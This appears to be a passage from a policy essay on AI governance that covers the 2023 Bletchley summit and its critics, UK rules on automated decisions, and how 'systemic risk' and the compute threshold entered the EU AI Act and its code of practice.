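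The organisers also named misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as risks, and wrote that they did not mean to minimise them. They left these risks out because they thought existing international and national processes could best deal with them. The international processes they had in mind included the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that had published AI principles in 2019; the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts; the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights; and the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on generative AI.

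This was a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting, because several international bodies were working on discrimination and none was working mainly on loss of control. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, later defended the choice on these grounds, describing Bletchley as a complement to work at the United Nations, the OECD and elsewhere. A narrow subject may also have helped governments that disagree sharply about civil rights and surveillance sign the same text. But the argument depends on other processes dealing with what the summit left out, and in the UK that process was the white paper, whose principles were not binding.

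The summit's scope widened before the delegates arrived. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, issued in late October, said that delegates would also discuss election disruption, bias, crime and online safety. The same week, the government published a discussion paper for the summit, with a notice that it did not represent government policy. The paper covered social harms as well as misuse and loss of control.

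The organisers divided the first day into eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society, which included bias and elections. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Present harms were therefore the subject of only one of the four sessions on risk, and only where frontier models caused them. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), delegates at another session raised the problem that "it is impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released", whereas a regulator can order a lender to stop using a credit score.

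On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts. In his closing statement as chair, which the UK government published, he gave priority to misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability, saying that participants had recognised these as "particularly pressing". He added that they had also discussed the effects on society substantively.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which has no legal force. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and also listed privacy, data protection and bias among the matters needing attention. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the summit a substantive contribution to global governance. It also found that the summit and Sunak's public conversation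 with Elon Musk afterwards had moved long-term risks to the forefront.

### What the open letter objected to

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. Three groups had coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (the federation of British unions), the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data. According to the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI not just tech bros*, the signatories included Amnesty International and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

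The signatories objected to the summit's guest list and its subject. They wrote that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised" while a few corporations got to shape the rules, as Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reported. In a passage that UNI Global Union quoted, they also complained of too much speculation about "remote 'existential risks'" from systems that those same corporations were building. They gave examples of harms that people already suffered, such as being fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender based on their postcode. The union statement in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* made the same point about hiring and firing.

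The letter's complaint about the guest list was largely fair. The organisers did admit a few critics, and the letter allowed for this by calling the involvement of civil society "selective and limited". One critic, Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute in New York, attended both days. In her speech to ministers and executives, which the institute published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she warned that a handful of companies were entrenching their dominance and said their business model had already caused serious harm to privacy. The letter's complaint about the summit's subject was weaker by the time the letter was published, because the government had added bias and elections to the programme. The government had not added dismissal by algorithm, and no rule on frontier models would help a worker dismissed that way.

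*AI Safety Summit*, by the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, added harms from the making of these models. Workers in Kenya had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic and sometimes traumatic text for ChatGPT, and people in Quilicura, Chile, faced a greater risk of drought because of a Google data centre. These cases complicate the split between present harms and frontier AI, because the frontier systems of 2023 were already causing harm, apart from any risk of extinction.

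### An institute without powers

Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's staff and work. The institute tests advanced models, does research on safety and shares information with other governments. It is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model or stop a launch. Companies may let it test their models before release, and several promised at Bletchley to do so.

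In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the UK government described the institute as "the first government-backed organisation of its kind anywhere in the world". Ministers now accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, but they still thought it was too early to legislate. They kept the five principles and the existing regulators, and gave those regulators £10 million to improve their expertise, a tenth of the taskforce's initial funding. The difference suggests that ministers considered the taskforce's work more urgent, although the figures cover only new money and the regulators already had budgets.

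This was layering in Streeck and Thelen's terms, because the government abolished nothing. The institute's early work also covered societal impacts, so even there the two agendas were not completely separate.

### Crisis and "governance fix"

Sarah Cheung, who researches the regulation of data and digital technology at the University of Edinburgh, studied how British officials described the risks of AI in 2023 in *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025). She starts from the alarm over "existential threats" that followed the release of generative AI models in late 2022 and early 2023. She argues that policymakers perceived a crisis and came to see AI as a threat to the public interest of humanity as a whole, and that the UK changed its approach in response. Her analysis treats ideas, along with interests and institutions, as causes of what governments do. She concludes that the ability to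 set the digital policy agenda is becoming a form of power in its own right.

The dates mostly support her. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the white paper came out, and no clearly stronger model reached the public between then and the summit. Ministers went from "premature" to an international summit while the technology on sale stayed about the same, so something other than a new capability must explain a good part of the change. But civil servants take months to write a white paper and had probably finished most of this one before they could try GPT-4, so they may have been catching up. The white paper's line on existential risk also shows that officials already had the idea before the crisis raised its priority. Spending, diplomacy and institutions changed, but British law on frontier models did not.

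In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024), Cheung repeats a question from Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry: if developers believe their products are so dangerous, why don't they pause? But she also doubts that the older approach, based on individual rights, is enough. People now meet, argue and learn online, where generative AI can replace the other person with an imitation, and a right to contest one's own credit score does not address that. She thinks regulators should state whom they mean by "the public" before they regulate in its name.

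In *Governance fix?*, Inga Ulnicane (2024) of the University of Birmingham compared the summit with the G7's Hiroshima process and the OECD's reports on generative AI, the first international initiatives on the subject. She judged them by the standards of Responsible Innovation, an approach based on examining what a technology is for and giving the public a part in shaping it. She found many overlapping decision-making centres, dominated by a few developed countries. Officials treated AI mostly as a set of risks to manage and argued about whether those risks were existential or immediate. They said much less about which social problems AI should help solve.

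Ulnicane calls this a "governance fix". She adapts the term from "technological fix", the belief that engineers can solve a social problem quickly without politics. In a blog post on the article, she explains that a governance fix likewise relies on experts, who can design it quickly without public debate about goals. She considers it a paradox that a small group governs generative AI when very large numbers of people use it.

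Ulnicane's criticism would still apply if the organisers of Bletchley had given bias all eight roundtables, since the same people would have attended. It therefore supports the open letter's point about participation more than its point about extinction. The public has little to contribute to a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, as a critic of Ulnicane could point out, but somebody must also decide how much danger is acceptable, and technical skill does not settle that. *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*, a commentary from the European University Institute in Florence, takes a similar position. Its contributors ask who defines the frontier agenda, which they consider a more fundamental question than the safety testing that took up much of the attention at the summit.

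### Automated decisions after the Data (Use and Access) Act

The summit's organisers had left bias and discrimination partly to national processes. In Britain, a bill to loosen the law on automated decisions got further than any other such process.

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22's prohibition on fully automated significant decisions and its three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that prohibition with a general permission, and its main provisions have been in force since February 2026. A company can now automate a significant decision on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The old restrictions still broadly apply to sensitive data such as health records.

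The company must still tell the person about the decision and offer the same safeguards as under Article 22, including human intervention on request. Under the act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human had any "meaningful" involvement in it, so an employer cannot avoid these duties by having a clerk approve whatever the software proposes. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

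A British borrower in the position of OQ, the woman whom a German lender refused, could therefore still demand a human review and an explanation. But she could no longer argue that the decision was unlawful from the start for meeting none of the three exceptions. The act puts more of the burden on her, since she has to find out about the decision and challenge it. The SCHUFA judgment would not bind a British court, because the EU's judges issued it after Britain had left.

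The loosening of Article 22 began before the safety summit and had a separate cause. A group of Conservative members of Parliament proposed abolishing the article in 2021, and the government consulted on the idea that September. It introduced a bill to relax the article in July 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. That bill lapsed with the 2024 election, and the new Labour government brought in its own with a similar clause. Both governments wanted to help the economy by making it easier for companies to use data, and they pursued the change while attention to catastrophic risk first rose and then fell.

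### Paris, Delhi and the missing bill

The summits continued, but their focus moved away from safety. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that before the next summit, in Paris, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. France named the Paris meeting, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and its programme left out any follow-up on the companies' promises, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* quotes the American vice-president, JD Vance, telling the delegates "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", and gives several possible reasons for the shift, including new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry over AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. British officials wanted more clarity on global governance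 and more about national security.

Later that week, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes like fraud and child abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, praises Britain for helping to build international cooperation on AI safety and calls what followed a sharp turn.

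That week, talk of existential risk lost ground with ministers, but the agenda focused on present harms did not benefit. Bias lost its modest place in the institute's work, while the testing of dangerous capabilities continued under the heading of national security.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Over three meetings the title had changed from safety to action to impact, and the hosts organised the programme around people, planet and progress. This made development and access to AI much more prominent, which answers part of Ulnicane's complaint about purpose. The summit brought binding rules no closer. Chatham House, a London foreign affairs institute, argued in a 2026 paper that progress on binding international governance had stalled and that a major AI crisis could quickly change what was politically possible. Cheung found something similar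 in 2023, when the perception of a crisis was enough to change what was politically possible.

Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. This addressed the gap left by the white paper, but advisers disagreed about how far a bill should go. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute accepted that ministers might start with a narrow bill on frontier safety. It wanted such a bill to build scientific understanding and regulatory capacity, and advised ministers to present it as only one part of a wider plan. It also proposed making the safety institute independent.

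No bill followed. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a harsher international climate. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list a frontier bill.

A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The committee had begun its inquiry in 2025 with questions about privacy, discrimination and whether people could get a remedy, subjects that the organisers of the Bletchley summit had left to other processes. Its proposal went much further than Labour's promised law on a few powerful models, which would not cover an employer with a biased hiring tool. The committee was also asking the government to abandon the March 2023 decision to manage AI with existing regulators.

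## The EU AI Act: how systemic risk was added to high-risk uses

The EU already has a comprehensive AI law of the kind the British committee wants. When the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the bill dealt almost entirely with present harms. By December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the text, it also included rules for the most capable general-purpose models and a new legal concept, systemic risk.

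### A law about uses

The Commission modelled its proposal on product safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that products such as toys and lifts are safe before selling them. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems included software for ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing benefit claims. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, would have to manage its risks, check the data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Most other software would face few or no new duties. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk, an estimate meant to counter criticism that it was overregulating.

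This design works if the provider knows what the software is for. A general-purpose AI model, as the act eventually called it, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could write a poem, answer a customer or summarise a CV, and none of these was its intended use. A software company that built a hiring tool on such a model became the provider of a high-risk system and was responsible for a model that it had not trained and could not inspect.

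The 2021 proposal gave model developers hardly any duties. Suppliers of pre-trained models were only supposed to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that built on them. According to Kutterer, the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, trained for one task such as classifying images, and assumed that these companies would obtain the information they needed.

### The Council's three answers

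National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, and a different country chairs it every six months. Three presidencies in a row answered the question differently.

In November 2021 Slovenia added an Article 52a that imposed duties on general-purpose AI only when somebody sold or used it for a purpose the act covered. In 2022 France instead applied certain high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency extended all the high-risk duties to these systems, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). But the Czech text left the Commission to work out the details later, which in Kutterer's account let the governments avoid a clash over their growing differences.

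The governments adopted the Czech version on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they had begun working on rules for general-purpose AI before it drew wide public attention. But their rules still depended on high-risk uses, and a developer could avoid the rules by forbidding those uses in its terms of service.

### Parliament turns to the models themselves

The European Parliament was slower, so its members were still working on their version when ChatGPT passed 100 million users in January 2023. On 17 April, Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that the two members in charge of the bill, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, had called, with colleagues from several political groups, for a global summit on AI.

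Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), from the Greens to the conservatives, signed a letter that described the AI Act as a law for "specific high-risk use-cases" and called for "a complementary set of preliminary rules" for powerful general-purpose AI. They shared some of the concerns in the previous month's pause letter and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", but they accepted what they saw as its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act but did not ask for a pause.

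Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. Article 28b of that version covered every foundation model, whatever its use. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose when content was AI-generated, design the model not to produce illegal content, and summarise the copyrighted material they had trained it on.

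Parliament had moved the duties from the use of AI to the model itself, but it had barely changed the list of harms. The list did not include weapons or loss of control, which were introduced in the autumn.

### The dispute of November 2023

The Commission, the Council and Parliament settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. At the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament gave up its demand for the same rules on all foundation models, and the negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with strict duties only for the most powerful models. On 5 November Spain, which now chaired the Council, circulated a draft that would require developers in the top tier to assess systemic risks and submit to audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define that tier. The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted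 the criteria written into the act.

Four days later, at a technical meeting, France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules on foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Opponents of the tiers called them a "regulation within regulation" that would hold back European developers such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral and endanger the act's risk-based approach. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) replied that a code without outside checks or sanctions would amount to a statement of lofty principles, and that the costs would fall on the thousands of smaller companies and public bodies that build on the models.

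On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and used computing power as the first measure of systemic risk. Spain's next draft, dated 28 November, appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) and differs from the final act on several relevant points.

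| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation that creates a presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | A second threshold for systemic risk | One of several criteria that the Commission considers |
| Harms in the definition of systemic risk | Harm to products, capital, services and society, including national security, public policy and public health | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society |
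| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |

The last trilogue began on 6 December. The negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours and the rest of the act late on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed on models. The act kept the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but only as a way to comply with binding duties. Parliament lost ground on the second day, when the governments won exceptions to the ban on real-time facial recognition by police, an older issue that civil rights groups had pressed for years.

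### The definition of systemic risk

The final definition, which Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quote in full, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- The risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
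- The risk can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the companies that build on it and on to their customers.

In the text of 7 December that Kutterer analysed, a risk needed both the reach and the harmful effects. The final wording accepts either.

Recital 110 of the act gives examples of systemic risk. Recitals form the act's explanatory preamble, which guides courts and officials but is not binding by itself. Several of the examples come from the older agenda: discriminatory content, bias that harms individuals or communities, violations of privacy, and damage to democratic processes. Others were new to the act, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with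 human intent". The last of these is close to what Bostrom described in 2014.

The legislators wrote catastrophic risk into the preamble without mentioning extinction or existential risk. The largest event the recital describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. The list of risks is open, so a regulator could consider something worse.

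Discrimination has a less secure place in the Act's definition of systemic risk than in its rules on high-risk systems. Even a small company that sells one hiring tool has to check its data for bias. To count as a systemic risk, discrimination must be large in scale and specific to the most advanced models, but simple models discriminate too. Kutterer reviewed the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, including bias, disinformation, help with weapons and loss of privacy, and noted that most had already appeared in smaller models. She identified one newly observed risk, which arose when GPT-4 worked with other systems. Self-replication remained hypothetical. She suggested that if regulators took "specific to" literally, many known risks might fall outside the definition even after they had become systemic.

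Uuk and colleagues read the definition more broadly. They searched the academic literature for large-scale risks from AI, selected 86 of 1,781 documents, and sorted the risks into 13 categories, including discrimination, fundamental rights, loss of control and warfare. Their search terms described scale, such as "catastrophic", "existential" and "societal", and none mentioned discrimination, so its appearance is some evidence that scholars consider it a large-scale risk. But the team recorded what others had written without judging whether it was plausible, so they could not settle what the law covers. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The drafters of the code of practice, a guide to compliance that followed in 2025, had to choose between the two readings.

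### The 10^25 threshold and the duties above it

Under Article 51, which activeMind.legal reproduces, a model enters the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities according to technical tests and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission's criteria, which the Future of Life Institute lists on its website about the act, include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

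The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in all of a model's training, which commentators often confuse with operations per second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the data). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just short of the threshold. A model with twice as many parameters, trained on the same data, would be well over it.

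The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the computation threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies develop. Computation is a more practical measure than capability tests because a developer can calculate it before the model exists.

During the negotiations, the proposed thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. Kutterer traces the idea to the Centre for the Governance of AI and to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had cited 10^26 that July. President Biden's executive order of 30 October and Spain's draft a month later also used 10^26. By choosing 10^25 instead, the negotiators ensured that the act would cover at least one existing model. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought that only GPT-4 met the threshold. About 25 models had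 exceeded it by 2025, according to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025).

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines set a rough lower limit of 10^23 operations for this group, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes. Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

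- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Free and open-source models escape some of the basic duties but none of these four.

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but a new body, the Commission's AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Spain's draft described the office as the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models. Under the same draft, the EU's data protection supervisor could observe meetings of the board that advises on the act but could not vote.

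### What changed the legislators' minds

ChatGPT's release explains why lawmakers extended regulation from uses to models better than it explains why they took up catastrophic risk. France had extended duties to general-purpose AI in mid-2022, so the problem of responsibility was already under discussion before the chatbot appeared. In November 2023 the Council's officials still described both institutions' proposals as attempts to share responsibility fairly among the companies involved. But ChatGPT made it hard to keep treating the model as just a component, because millions of people were now using one almost directly.

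The MEPs' letter is the clearest link between the Act and the warnings of 2023. Its signatories cited the pause letter, agreed with part of it and promised a specific change to the law, which Parliament made within two months. But the duties they wrote were about rights, safety and democracy. The pause letter apparently helped persuade them that the models needed rules, but not that extinction was the reason.

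The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went further in her annual speech to Parliament on 13 September. She read out the extinction statement in full as an example of "very real threats" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then asked for quick adoption of the AI Act and proposed a global panel on AI like the one on climate change, but did not mention an amendment on extinction. Her speech is good evidence that the warnings had reached the top of the Commission. Two months later the Commission put forward a text that included systemic risk, but the speech alone does not show that the warnings led to it.

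The AI Act's rules on systemic risk took much of their form from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law sets general duties for all platforms and stricter ones for very large platforms and search engines, which must assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to elections and fundamental rights. The companies had to submit their first assessments in August 2023, so officials in Brussels could draw on the term and the procedure that autumn. Under Spain's draft, a model built into a very large platform was presumed to meet the AI Act's duties through the Digital Services Act, unless significant new risks emerged. The right to contest a classification resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest technology companies. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (2026) treats systemic risk management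 as a pattern across several EU laws.

Kutterer thinks time pressure, the debate on existential risk and the similarity to the platform law all probably played a part. The Act's text supports this. Its tiers and the term "systemic risk" resemble those in the platform law, while self-replication, weapons and the compute threshold come from the literature on frontier models. The bill was also already being negotiated, so people with new concerns needed only an amendment, which is much easier to get than a new law.

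The AI Act borrowed the term "systemic risk" from finance, where it means the danger that one institution's failure will spread through the whole system, as in 2008. Carey points out that the Act extends the term to harm that models do to society, which is harder to define and measure. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, applied the financial meaning to the same models when it issued a warning about systemic cyber risks from frontier AI.

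### Lobbying on both sides

The best-documented lobbying aimed to keep the models out of the act. Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers, obtained by the German watchdog LobbyControl, show that the company wanted rules only on applications, and the German government adopted this position. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, from June to November 2023. In France, Mistral had the support of Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs. While in office in 2022, he had said "we need more regulation", but a year later he helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies against the AI Act. Across the Commission, 78 percent of senior officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with business.

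AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that an AI Act that excluded foundation models would be a "historic failure". The Future of Life Institute had reached the MEPs through its pause letter. The laboratories that warned of existential risk also had access to policymakers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet them. OpenAI's earlier lobbying in Brussels had shown that companies could warn publicly about extinction and still resist legal duties on their current products.

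Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had won a major victory for large technology companies, nearly the opposite of Agence Europe's verdict. The two were comparing the deal with different texts. Parliament won relative to the self-regulation that three governments wanted in November, because the deal's duties are binding. But the deal dropped the requirement in Parliament's June text that providers of models below the threshold check for risks to fundamental rights, so the companies won relative to that text. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final act "perfectly manageable for us".

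Given the timing and the papers, the companies probably influenced the German and French governments. But both governments also had their own reasons to want a national AI industry, so the meetings are not enough to establish how much difference the lobbying made.

### Did the act abandon its risk-based approach?

The objection that France, Germany and Italy raised in November 2023 persisted after the negotiations, and Carey makes a more academic version of it. He argues that the rules on systems match the burden to the use, while the rules on models only distinguish between those that pose systemic risk and those that do not, which gives up the proportionality central to risk-based law. He also thinks the threshold measures the wrong thing, because a model just below it could do great damage inside critical infrastructure while one above it might do none. Developers can now improve a model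 by having it compute for longer when it answers, which does not add to the training compute that the threshold counts. The law also compares each model with the best existing ones, so its standard is always based on models that developers have already built.

Kutterer denies that the Act departed substantially from the risk-based approach. In her view, the new category extends that approach to systemic risks, which the old categories could not capture because such risks are not tied to a single use. The rules affect few developers and help everyone who builds on their models. The documentation may also help people seeking redress for an AI-assisted decision. Verfassungsblog adds that the same model can end up in cancer detection, teaching and credit scoring, so a bias that its developer misses spreads to all of them.

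The disagreement is partly about what "risk-based" means. If it means that duties follow from a known use, the act did depart from that approach in 2023. But the act is still risk-based if the term means heavier duties where more harm seems likely, and Carey's contrast between the two halves then looks too sharp. The older rules also draw a hard line, since a hiring tool is on the high-risk list and a film recommendation system is not. Spain's draft required measures against systemic risk to be proportionate to the risk's severity and probability.

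Carey's criticism of the threshold is harder to answer, and Kutterer shares much of it. She expected the threshold to become less useful as smaller models with better data overtook larger ones. The legislators also expected this. Recital 111, in the version Mishcon de Reya publishes, calls the threshold "initial" and calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. Until the Commission makes them, the threshold, though a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, is a reasonable first filter for deciding which models to examine.

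The rules on systemic risk took effect before the older proposals on high-risk uses. Article 51, which classifies models as posing systemic risk, has applied since 2 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 51*). In July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a job applicant rejected by a biased program still lacks the protections that the Commission proposed in 2021. The amendment's stated purpose was to simplify the rules (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), so the delay does not prove that concern about systemic risk led the EU to postpone the older duties.

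## The EU code of practice: which risks became compulsory

Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, but the act does not specify which dangers they must test for or how much danger is acceptable. The European Commission asked independent experts to specify both in a code of practice. They wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The experts moved discrimination from the main list of risks to an optional one in the third draft, then partly reversed the change in the final text.

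### What signatories agree to do

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show the Commission's AI Office that they are meeting their duties, and companies that do not sign have to show this in some other way. Even following the code fully is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The risks are therefore compulsory only for companies that accept the safety chapter.

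Before releasing a model, a signatory has to identify the systemic risks it poses, write scenarios of how each could lead to harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with limits it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. A company worried that its model could help someone make a nerve agent might define one level of capability at which the model explains textbook chemistry, and a higher one at which it guides a beginner past the difficult steps. At least one level must lie beyond what the model can do now, and the company has to plan the safeguards each level would require. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again.

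The company reports all of this to the AI Office. Georgetown University's CSET, a security and technology research centre, considered the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. But companies set their own limits, so the AI Office mostly has to judge whether their reasoning is sound.

The drafters gave signatories a list of risks they must always assess, because a company will not test for a risk it has not identified. Most of the dispute was about which risks belonged on the list.

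### From six risks to four

Nine chairs and vice-chairs drafted the safety chapter. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was vice-chair of the group on governance. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

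The first draft named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action* and DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* both list them. The second draft reduced the list to five by treating automated AI research as part of the risk that people lose oversight of a model.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept discrimination on the list of compulsory risks. This category covered the widespread use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems" that could illegally discriminate against large numbers of people, as well as bias that passes from one model into many products. For two drafts, the list therefore included the older concern with automated decisions along with biological weapons and loss of control.

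| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list | Main list |
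| Harmful manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of oversight | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list | Optional | Developer must consider it, and assess it fully only if it finds a systemic risk |
| Privacy | Suggested as a further risk | Developer must consider it | Optional | Same as for discrimination |

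The decisive change came on 11 March 2025 with the third draft. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, objected that only four risks still required assessment. Developers had to set levels of danger only for those four. Discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent were on the optional list. Two of the three critics were taking part in the drafting, and Laura Caroli had helped write the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament.

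They used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example. Based on its developer's statements, its training computation fell below the act's threshold, but the AI Office could still classify it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. Signing the third draft would not have required DeepSeek to address the harmful bias that testers had found in R1.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed corporate pressure for the change. They reported that an unnamed participant at a workshop on the code had talked about reducing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. But someone could hold that view without any company asking them to. The chairs' backgrounds do not explain the change either, because the same people had twice put discrimination on the main list.

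The chairs' explanation of the draft provides more direct evidence. Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, quoted it in a letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning*. The chairs wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. According to the letter, all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited failed to address human rights and child abuse material meaningfully, and Meta's and Google's left out bias. If the chairs followed these frameworks, companies influenced the compulsory list through their earlier choices about what to test for, whether or not they lobbied over the draft.

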